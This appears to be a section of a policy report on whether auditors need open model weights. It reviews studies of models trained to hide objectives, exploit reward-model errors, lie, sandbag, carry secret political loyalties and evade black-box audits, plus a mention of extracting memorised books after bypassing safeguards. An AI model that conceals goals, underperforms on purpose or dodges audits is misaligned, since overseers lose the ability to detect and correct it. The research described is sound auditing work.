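Advocates of deeper access most often cite an auditing game that Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The researchers, many of them at Anthropic, first taught a model about errors in reward models, the automated graders that developers use to train chatbots. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the graders scored recipes higher when they contained chocolate.

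Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. The three with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on deceptive models, classifies such audits into three approaches: searching the training data, questioning the model, and studying its internal activity. Between them, the successful teams used all three. To study internal activity, they used sparse autoencoders, which break it down into features that people can often interpret.

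This result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't show how much the weights alone helped. The successful teams also had the training data, which included documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit. Someone who downloads an open-weight model rarely has anything similar. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers' published descriptions of their models often omit even how much data they filtered out. Also, only one team in the game lacked deeper access, so its failure could partly reflect the people on it.

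### Access, data and computing power on one grid

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, separate some of the resources that the game combined. They simulate the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out the audit from labelled examples. They then vary three things:

- **Access** starts with the model's answer alone. The next step adds its raw score or output probabilities, and later steps add its hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), beginning near the output.
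- **Data** is the number of queries, or of recorded conversations, that the auditor can use.
- **Compute** is the number of parameters in the probe. It measures how elaborate the analysis is, not what it costs to run the model.

They trained the probe 64 times for each combination, with different random seeds, on each of three audit tasks.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. The probe based each estimate on between 4 and 100 queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, or four to ten percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

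That makes sense, because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees. Compute may have appeared valuable partly because of the method. A real auditor could estimate the gap without training a network, by averaging the model's answers for each group and subtracting one average from the other.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. To make the swaps hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose inputs that resembled the real query but received the opposite answer with similar confidence. They used 1,500 more small classifiers and measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

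A probe given only the model's answers scored about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though that average includes probes given as few as one query per model. Beyond about 100 queries, additional queries helped little.

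Access was therefore decisive, but publishing weights helps in a simpler way than the experiment suggests. Someone who downloads a model and runs it herself gets its answers directly, so the developer can't swap them. However, running her own copy doesn't show her whether the company's own service uses the published model.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public collection in which each reply is labelled as honest or a lie. In the main test, the models answered questions about simple factual statements after an instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. These are the average AUROC scores over the four models, with the largest probe:

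| What the probe could see | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The first hidden layer brought most of the gain. With that layer, 100 conversations gave a slightly higher score than 3,000 without it. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the average score. With 3,000 conversations, text alone scored about 0.80 for Mistral and 0.93 for Gemma, so an auditor of Gemma had much less to gain from access to the hidden layers.

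The high scores did not carry over to other kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on models that denied knowing something they knew, gave a wrong answer to a question with a harmful purpose, or misdescribed themselves. Probes given all layers and the most training data averaged 0.67 on these lies, down from 0.99. For Llama and Mistral, the probes detected deliberately wrong answers no better than guessing. More training data often made the probes worse at recognising unfamiliar lies, and deeper access sometimes did too.

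One likely reason is that the models were told to deceive, and their internal activity may have reflected that instruction as well as the lie. A probe could then score well by detecting the instruction. That signal would be missing in a model that lies without being told to, so the 0.98 in the table probably overstates how well probes would work in real audits.

The grid also leaves out much of the access Casper and colleagues had in mind. Its deepest level lets the auditor read internal activity, but not alter the weights, fine-tune the model or search the training data. Goyal and colleagues suggest that future work extend the grid to weights and training data.

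### What more queries can and cannot settle

For some questions an auditor can make up for missing weights simply by asking more. Take the letting agent's software from the earlier example, and suppose that outsiders can reach it only through an API. An auditor wants to know whether it approves applicants less often if they mention a disability. If it approves about half of each group and she submits *n* applications per group, the standard error of the estimated gap is

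√(0.5 × 0.5/*n* + 0.5 × 0.5/*n*) = √(0.5/*n*).

With 50 applications per group, the standard error of the measured gap is 10 percentage points, so a true gap of five points would be indistinguishable from random variation. With 5,000 per group, the standard error falls to one point, which is small enough to detect the same gap. At a tenth of a cent per query, the larger test would cost $10.

The auditor can get an even more precise estimate by submitting each application twice, once with the disability mentioned and once without. If mentioning it changes the decision from approval to rejection in 5% of pairs, and never from rejection to approval, 50 pairs give a standard error of about 0.03. Having the model's weights would let her run the test without the provider's permission and repeat it later on the same version, but it wouldn't make the estimate more precise.

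Rare faults are much harder to find this way. Suppose the software rejects everyone who has worked for a certain company, and one application in a million mentions that company. An auditor who submits 10,000 typical applications has about a 1% chance of including one that does. If she finds no faults, she can be 95% confident only that faults affect fewer than about 3 in 10,000 applications like those she tried.

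Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built language models that were secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme action on the politician's behalf, but only if the user already held extreme views in the politician's favour. With such users, the models did this in about 70% of test conversations. None of the five black-box techniques tested exposed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, even if she knew what kind of user triggered it. When she did know the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

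Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods, so their study doesn't show that the weights would have helped. They did find suspicious examples by having another AI model read samples of the training data, even when only about 3% of it was tainted, though false alarms increased as the tainted share fell. Outsiders may need the data more than the weights to find this sort of fault.

Queries also can't show what a model could do after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model has to exist before anyone can query it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning can be useful to an auditor but leaves much uncertain. At AISI, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities during tests. Another team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two. The auditors could question the models and read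 their internal activity, but they judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three that weren't sandbagging.

With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two right, the same score they would have got by labelling all five as sandbaggers. Training on a single correct example of the test task had restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too. Fine-tuning was therefore a good way to learn what a model could do, but a poor way to establish that it had been sandbagging. That may be enough for a regulator worried about dangerous abilities, but not for anyone who wants to accuse a developer of rigging a test.

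### Benchmarks where black-box methods did better

The largest comparison of auditing tools offers little evidence that looking inside a model is always better. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor, investigating each model and then making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

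With an ordinary chat interface, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. All three were black-box tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. White-box tools raised success from 40% to 47% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but they made the agent slightly worse on average on the models with the strongest training against confession.

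One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of that model, the chat interface exposed it in 1 of 16 attempts. Sparse autoencoders raised the count to 8, and two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15. Another hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. No white-box tool helped expose it, but one black-box tool succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model.

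Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use evidence from its tools. In one case, sparse autoencoders found features related to programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have got more from the same tool. Stronger agents may close this gap, but the November review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports no clear gains for auditing agents from activation oracles, models that describe another model's internal activity in words.

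Earlier work supports the same conclusion. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Writing the start of the model's reply and letting it continue revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. White-box methods usually helped too, but less. A model that refuses a question outright may not need to retrieve the secret, so its internal activity may contain no trace of it.

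Some of these winning methods are called "black-box" because they need no access to a model's internal activity. The name is misleading, since they do require control over the format of a conversation. The auditor may have to write the start of the model's reply, or have the model write the user's next message. Someone with the weights can always do both, but an ordinary chat application allows neither, and an API provider can refuse them. A ban on publishing weights could therefore deprive outsiders of the best black-box methods as well as the white-box ones.

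*Pando* (2026) tests when internal access helps by comparing methods that get the same number of queries, so that white-box tools are not credited with information that more questioning would have produced. When a model explained its decisions faithfully, asking it worked at least as well as every white-box method. White-box tools had an advantage only in some cases where the model gave no explanation or a misleading one, which are also the cases where an auditor has most reason to distrust the developer.

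The gain from deeper access also depends on the type of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that give clinical advice. All three white-box tools it tested helped an auditing agent find racial bias. But one of them, steering (altering the model's internal activity while it answers), lowered the agent's success rate at finding age bias by 21 percentage points.

### How closely planted flaws resemble real ones

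Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know the right answer when they score the auditors. They usually do this with a short burst of fine-tuning on one narrow topic, which can leave unusually clear traces in a model's internal activity. In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box methods looked unrealistically good on one set of models because the training had filled the models' internal activity with signs of the planted secret. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Flaws that arise gradually in ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find than planted ones.

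The error can also go in the opposite direction. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to deceive the auditors. This imitates a malicious developer fairly well, but it may produce models that are harder to catch than those that go wrong by accident. A model that arrived at a reason to underperform on its own might reveal it in its written reasoning.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted flaws carries over to flaws that arise naturally. Auditors in these games usually know that there is something to find, and sometimes what kind of thing it is, while real auditors don't. Real auditors also have to avoid false accusations, which most of the games don't penalise. In AuditBench, an agent that made nine wrong guesses and one right one was counted as successful, but a journalist who published all ten would have made nine false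 accusations.

The size of the models is another reason for caution, particularly with the fairness and manipulation results of Goyal and colleagues. Their classifiers take five numbers as input and have fewer than 900 parameters, whereas Llama 3.3 has 70 billion. The finding that access adds little to a fairness estimate should hold for larger models, because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap. There is less reason to expect that the finding about which hidden layers expose a manipulated answer will also hold. The language models in these experiments mostly date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind the best open-weight models of late 2026.

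Auditors of the leading closed models often have about as much access as the API-only team had in the game by Marks and colleagues. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that outside access is often limited to an API and depends on the developer's discretion. They expect deeper access to become more important as auditors reach the limits of black-box methods.

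Researchers also needed access to weights to test how well auditors perform without it. AuditBench, the AISI game and the study of secret loyalties all used fine-tuned versions of Llama or Qwen models that anyone could download. The game by Marks and colleagues is the exception, because the developer's own staff could supply the model.

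## What published research shows about the use of open and closed models

The auditing experiments show what people can do with a model's weights when they are looking for a deliberately hidden flaw. When researchers choose their own questions, their published papers show that they usually use weights to build something. Several studies since October 2025 have counted how papers use open and closed models. They find heavy use of both, but they measure research in general, and only part of that research is scrutiny of models.

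### What researchers do with weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studied what open models let researchers do that closed ones don't. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 3, and searched for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family and kept those whose use of the model required its weights, using OpenAI's fine-tuning API as the standard for what a closed model allows. This left 258 entries from 242 papers, since some papers appeared under more than one family. For comparison, they collected 137 entries from 135 papers that used closed models.

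One study identified eight kinds of model use. Prompting works equally well on a closed model. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly require weights, since APIs offer only limited versions of both. The other five always require weights: compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, continuing its general training on large amounts of text, combining it with other models, testing how it runs on particular chips, and modifying it in other ways. Fine-tuning was the most common, at 67% of the 258 entries, followed by examination and compression at 27% each.

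Researchers did much less with closed models. All 129 closed-model entries from the main search involved prompting, and none involved fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues searched separately for papers that fine-tuned a closed model and found eight, all of which used OpenAI's API.

Weights clearly allow a wider range of work, but the 67% that fine-tuned is a share only of papers that needed weights. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, because a closed model would have served as well. The share among all papers that use open models is unknown and presumably lower. Of the 100 Llama 3 papers they reviewed, 50 needed weights, but some of the other 50 only mentioned the model, so the review doesn't show how many Llama 3 users could have managed without weights.

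Which methods required access to model weights also changed during the project. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, counted as needing weights because OpenAI's API didn't offer it when researchers wrote the papers. By June 2025 the API offered it, but OpenAI had lowered its limit on training data from 1 GB to 512 MB. A research group that plans a long project around an API has to adapt to such changes.

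The sample leans towards well-known work on models released by April 2024, so it is weak evidence about current ones. University researchers took part in 87% of the open-model papers and company researchers in 50%, and the two groups often worked together. Some of the company papers are not external scrutiny, such as one in which Meta researchers extended the length of text that Meta's Llama 2 could handle.

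### Building with a model and examining it

Much of this research uses a model as a tool, whereas scrutiny examines the model itself. For example, in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, read 74,029 papers and list the models each one used. Their study depends on open weights, but it does not examine whether Gemma is safe or fair.

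The CSET study can't separate scrutiny of models from other research, because it sorted papers by what researchers did to a model, not why they did it. One team fine-tuned several open models to answer chemistry questions better. Another fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples and found that both became more willing to answer harmful requests. Both teams fine-tuned models, but only the second tested a developer's safety work. The examination category is just as mixed, since it includes both a study in which small edits to one layer of a model led to harmful answers about biotechnology and finance, and general work on how models learn from examples in a prompt.

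There seems to be no published count of how much safety research or auditing needs model weights. Tse and colleagues write that some interpretability and alignment research does, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research among the benefits of open-weight models, but neither gives a share. CSET's 27% doesn't measure this either, because it is the share of papers needing weights that examined a model, whether for safety or any other purpose.

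A useful count would take a random sample of safety papers and audits, on both open and closed models, and record whether API access would have been enough to reach each conclusion. It would also need a rule for research into problems that open release itself creates. For example, according to the Singapore document, the best methods for making a model permanently forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Researchers need weights to find that out, but the result would matter less if nobody published weights.

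*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, comes closer to measuring scrutiny because it covers only claims about models that already existed, leaving out those that a paper's authors trained themselves. Its makers took papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. They ranked the papers by keywords and had a language model extract findings from the top 972. They then sorted the 1,026 findings by type of evidence:

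- **Observational** findings describe a pattern without measuring it against anything.
- **Correlational** findings measure something and compare it across models, layers or conditions.
- **Interventional** findings come from changing something inside the model and recording the effect.

Closed models had almost no interventional findings, while open-weight models had a wide range. This is nearly true by definition, because outsiders can't change the inside of a model that only its developer holds. The definition also understates what black-box work can show. The paired rental applications in the previous section, identical except for the mention of a disability, are a proper experiment, but *Modelpedia* would still call the result correlational because the auditor changes only the input, not the model.

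The keyword ranking probably also exaggerates the difference, because it gave extra points to papers that mention interpretability techniques. Even so, most findings about open models were also correlational. Researchers usually didn't intervene on the models even when they could have, so the number of papers on open models is a poor guide to how many people study their internals.

### Which conclusions need weights, and which need more

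In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask which conclusions researchers can draw from open and closed models. They find three problems with closed models.

A provider may change a model without announcing it, so earlier results may no longer hold. Between March and June 2023, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%.

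Published research also describes a problem called credit assignment. A chat service can contain hidden instructions, filters, web search and more than one model, and a tester can't tell which of these produced an answer. A tester who has the weights can run the language model alone.

Finally, closed models restrict access to information such as the probabilities they give to words. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned that a camper without a pillow could stuff a sweater with leaves but not with water. The best test is to compare the probabilities the model gives to "leaves" and "water". Asking it in a chat window which word fits better tests how well it answers questions about language instead.

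| What the researcher wants to do | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check, such as proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if, in addition, she can separate the model from the rest of the service | Yes |
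| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if, in addition, the provider reveals more than text | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal workings | No | Sometimes |

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models, as companies now offer them, are unsuitable for most of the work in the last four rows. This is too strict for many audits, because the paper is about conclusions that hold for future behaviour or for language models in general, and an auditor may only need to show what a service did to people last week. If 5,000 test applications show that a tenant-screening service marks down disabled applicants, its provider is accountable for that even if the model changes the next month.

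Such an auditor may also not want to separate the model from the rest of the service, because rejected applicants have to deal with the whole thing, including its filters and hidden instructions. For research on how AI affects people and for evidence of harm, Michaelov and colleagues recommend studying the systems that people actually use. One documented harmful answer proves that a product can give it. So even without the weights, outsiders can do much of the work that leads most directly to accountability. They need weights mainly to explain a fault or to predict whether it will turn up elsewhere.

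The entry in the last row is "sometimes" because weights don't record how a model developed during training. A researcher needs checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training, to find out when a model began to mark down foreign names, and the training data to find out which text caused this. Ideally, she would also have several training runs from different random starting points to rule out chance. A few research-oriented families, such as Pythia and OLMo, come with data and checkpoints. No developer of the eight families in the CSET study had published the original training data, so researchers may be unable to tell whether one of these models did well on a test because its training data included the questions.

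### Experiments that nobody can run again

The best evidence on versioning comes from Dong and colleagues, who examined papers from 2018 to June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Since 2023, 48% of papers have used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 54% have used at least one open-weight language model. OpenAI's models appear in 95% of the papers that used closed models. Dong and colleagues used the language model Gemma to list the models in each paper. They checked its lists for 100 papers by hand and found that 94.6% of the entries were correct.

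Of those closed-model papers, 71.6% used at least one version that its provider had since deprecated. A deprecated model may run for another year, so this figure overstates the loss of access. At least one version had already been shut down in 34.3% of the papers, though most of these also used other closed models that still worked. In 1,348 papers, or about 7%, every closed model had been shut down, so nobody outside the companies can repeat any of those papers' closed-model experiments.

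The totals are approximate because only 14% of mentions of closed models gave a precise version. For many of the rest, Dong and colleagues assigned a retirement date based on the model's general name. They regard their figures as lower bounds because they couldn't date every mention, but this method can also make the figures too high. A paper that says only "GPT-4o" may have used the version from May 2024, which OpenAI had deprecated, or the one from August 2024, which it hadn't.

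The share of papers that depend on a discontinued model has probably grown since June. OpenAI had scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and several other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The original version of GPT-5 is due to follow on 11 December, sixteen months after its release.

When a company disputes a finding about a model it has shut down, it can rerun the test if it has kept the weights, but the researcher who reported the fault can't. Dong and colleagues recommend that authors publish the raw outputs, or name an open-weight substitute and report its results too. Saved outputs are good evidence of what a model wrote, but they don't show how it would have answered questions the researcher didn't ask.

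An archived open-weight model solves this problem, but other obstacles can still prevent researchers from repeating a study. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) collected 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and 13 of those proved unusable on closer inspection. The team ran the remaining five studies and reproduced two in part and none in full.

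The reproduction team never got as far as testing most of the 85 studies, so Dong and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that none could be fully reproduced. For 64 of the 69 OpenAI papers, the attempt ended for lack of usable materials before anyone could learn whether the model had changed, so open weights would not have made those papers reproducible.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, analysed 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that the share providing both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same period. But the estimate relies on success rates from an earlier attempt to repeat only 22 studies. The seven things they checked for in each paper also did not include whether the model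 would remain available, so shared code would count in a paper's favour even if it called a model that had since been retired.

Researchers also abandon models they could still use. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models across 108,514 papers that cited them, separating actual use from passing mention. Use of a typical model released in 2019 peaked after four years, while use of one released in 2022 peaked after two. How long researchers kept using a model depended more on its release year than on whether its weights were open. This suggests that researchers stop using models more because newer ones appear than because old ones are shut down. A permanent copy is still valuable for checking old results, though few people may want to do so.

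### The turn towards Qwen

Researchers' use of open-weight models is growing quickly. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles from all fields and found 157,446 published between January 2023 and June 2026 whose authors used a language model in their research. This count excludes papers whose authors used one only for help with writing or similar chores. Dunivin sorted the articles with software trained on labelled examples. On passages held back from training, the software agreed with the labels about 89% of the time on whether authors had used a model.

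Dunivin separated papers that used a single family of models from papers that used several. Papers in the second group often compare models, so they include open ones almost automatically. The choice of family in the first group is therefore better evidence of what researchers prefer. The table gives the share of papers in each group that used a given family in the first half of 2026.

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
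|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

In 2023, GPT models accounted for 80.9% of the single-family papers. Much of the share they have lost since then has gone to Qwen. Llama's share of these papers peaked at 12.0% in 2025, and its share of the multi-family papers fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3%. Chinese models now make up about 60% of the open-weight choices in single-family papers.

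Language researchers have mostly adopted open models alongside closed ones. At the three main conferences that Dong and colleagues covered, the share of papers using an open-weight model rose from 23% in 2023 to 88% in 2026, while the share using a closed model rose from 33% to 65%.

Dunivin doubts that scientists are choosing openness for its own sake. Among papers that used a single model family, those from Chinese institutions had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, against 9.2% for those with no visible link to China, after adjustment for date and research field. If openness were the attraction, the Chinese papers should also have been more likely to use open models from elsewhere, but their chance of doing so was 15.0%, against 18.5% for the others. Price, language and familiarity are likelier reasons, though the data can't show which matters most.

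The geographical comparison is less reliable than the overall figures for Qwen, because Dunivin could find an institution's country for only about 40% of the Qwen papers from 2026. The overall figures don't depend on this information.

None of these numbers measures how many researchers used weights in the strict sense. Someone who sends prompts to Qwen through a hosting company's API counts as a user of an open-weight model, even though she could do the same with a closed one. Dunivin's 44% and CSET's 67% therefore measure different things, and multiplying them would be meaningless.

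### Who uses the larger models

Dong and colleagues also measured how unequally institutions use each type of model. They used the Gini index, which is 0 if every publishing institution has an equal share of the use and approaches 1 if a single institution has all of it. In 2026 the index was 0.82 to 0.83 for closed models and for open models with up to 10 billion parameters, and 0.90 for open models above 70 billion parameters.

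These values are high mostly because some institutions publish far more papers than others. Even for BERT and similar models from before ChatGPT, which almost anyone in the field can run, the figure has stayed near 0.81 since 2018. Small open models and closed models add little to this inequality, while the largest open models add a good deal.

Richer countries tend to use open-weight models in a larger share of their papers, even though the weights are free. In 2025, a country where that share was 10 percentage points higher had, on average, 32% higher income per person. The association was less consistent for closed models. It was slightly stronger than for open models in 2024 and not statistically significant in 2025. A correlation across 59 countries can't establish a cause, but the likely explanation is that running a model still costs money.

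A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one good graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 GB. Dong and colleagues used chips that hold 141 GB each, so storing the weights alone would take 15 of them. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce that to four chips, usually with some loss of quality.

### What fewer releases would take away

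Widespread use of open models doesn't show how much research would be lost without new ones. Researchers could keep using the open models in these studies, and their rapid move to Qwen suggests that many would easily switch to another company's models.

When a developer stops releasing weights, researchers can switch to another open model, but they lose a way to check that developer. If Meta stops publishing weights, for example, a laboratory can move from Llama to Qwen and continue most of its projects. However, its findings about Qwen cannot be used to hold Meta accountable. A count of papers that use open models would not show this loss.

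Most published research also uses models far too small to count as dangerous under current laws. In the papers that Dong and colleagues studied, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters. By the earlier rule of thumb, training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is about a fourteenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of the American thresholds. A duty that applied only above those thresholds would not affect these models, unless companies that stopped publishing their largest models also stopped publishing their small ones. A broad ban on importing or hosting Chinese models could disrupt far more of today's research, because it might cover Qwen models of every size.

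A threshold rule would put research on the largest open models at risk. Fewer groups do this work, but it bears most directly on the models that worry legislators. The model in a typical paper is much further behind the best closed models than the best open-weight models are. A small model may have no ability to hack networks, for example, so a researcher couldn't use it to find out whether safety training removes that ability or only hides it. Larger models may also recognise that they are being tested, or mislead testers in ways that an 8-billion-parameter model can't.

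Other findings hold for both open and closed models. In the study of fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, safety training weakened in both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In another paper in the CSET sample, GPT-3 and the first Llama were trained on sentences of the form "A is B", and both often failed to infer that B is A. The researchers could confirm each match only because OpenAI let them fine-tune its closed model. Where a developer allows no such access, outsiders can show a fault in an open model and suspect it in the closed one, but the developer can always reply that its model is different.

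## Cases in which outsiders examined a model and what followed

Unlike counts of papers, individual investigations can show whether a developer had to answer for what researchers found, if one follows them past publication to a correction, a lawsuit or an official decision. In several well-documented cases, access to weights made the findings more precise. But some of the clearest consequences followed from evidence that anyone with an account could have collected.

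### Memorised books

*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse makers of generative AI of infringing copyright. Plaintiffs often describe a language model as a store of copied works, while defendants say it contains only statistical patterns. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that which description fits depends on the book and the model. The study tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training.

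Their method needs the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated on the assumption that the model has written the earlier ones correctly. Suppose a phrase has five tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 95%, 99%, 90%, 98% and 97%. It will write the whole phrase with probability

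0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.80.

The chance of reproducing a passage falls quickly with its length. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the model reproduces the passage about 0.5% of the time, or once in 194 attempts, and at 50% per token the chance is below one in a quadrillion. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Ordinary prose allows many plausible next words, so a model that had never seen the passage would almost never reach this threshold. As a check, they tested the models on a novel published after the models were trained, and no passage came close to the threshold except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

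Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. Passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the book. The figure was 0.12% for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who had sued Meta. An average over all of Books3 would have hidden this difference, because the model had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages. When researchers gave the model the first few characters of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

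Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover books from four commercial models. They had no access to token probabilities, so they gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when simply asked, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. To exclude coincidences, the researchers counted only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. By this measure they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The repeated requests cost about $120 for Claude and $2.44 for Gemini. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

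| What the study could establish | Open-weight models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the model is to reproduce a given passage | Yes | No |
| Which parts of a book the model has not memorised | Yes, for the prompts used | No, because a refusal looks the same |
| Which model has memorised more | Yes | No, because the settings differed |
| What a paying customer could obtain | No | Yes |

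Refusals can hide how much a model has memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, perhaps because it had memorised no more, or perhaps only because its safeguards had started to work. The researchers could get more text by starting again at later chapters, but they could not measure what remained.

Without the weights, the first study would also have required far more runs of the model. *The Great Gatsby* contains about 27,000 overlapping passages of the kind Cooper and colleagues used, and with the weights each takes a single run. Someone who could only read the model's replies would need about 1,000 attempts per passage to expect one exact copy at the 0.1% threshold, or about 27 million attempts for the whole book.

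Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. After the 90 days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by then, but companies regularly retire old models, so the removal may have been unrelated to the study.

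### What courts did with evidence of memorisation

The clearest legal consequence came from a much simpler test of a closed model. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine songs, for example by requesting the chorus of "Atemlos". ChatGPT reproduced them, sometimes with small changes. In November 2025 a Munich court found that comparing these replies with the originals was enough to prove memorisation, even though GEMA didn't know what OpenAI had used for training. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, pay damages, and disclose how much it had used them and what it had earned. OpenAI appealed. In *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), the same court ruled partly in GEMA's favour against Suno, which makes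 a music generator.

GEMA therefore obtained an official finding, a duty on OpenAI to explain and a penalty, all without seeing any weights. Its simple prompts helped. The court held OpenAI responsible for the replies because OpenAI controlled the process, but said responsibility could shift to a user who provoked a reply. By that reasoning, text that Gemini repeats on request is better evidence than text that Claude repeats only after someone has defeated its safeguards.

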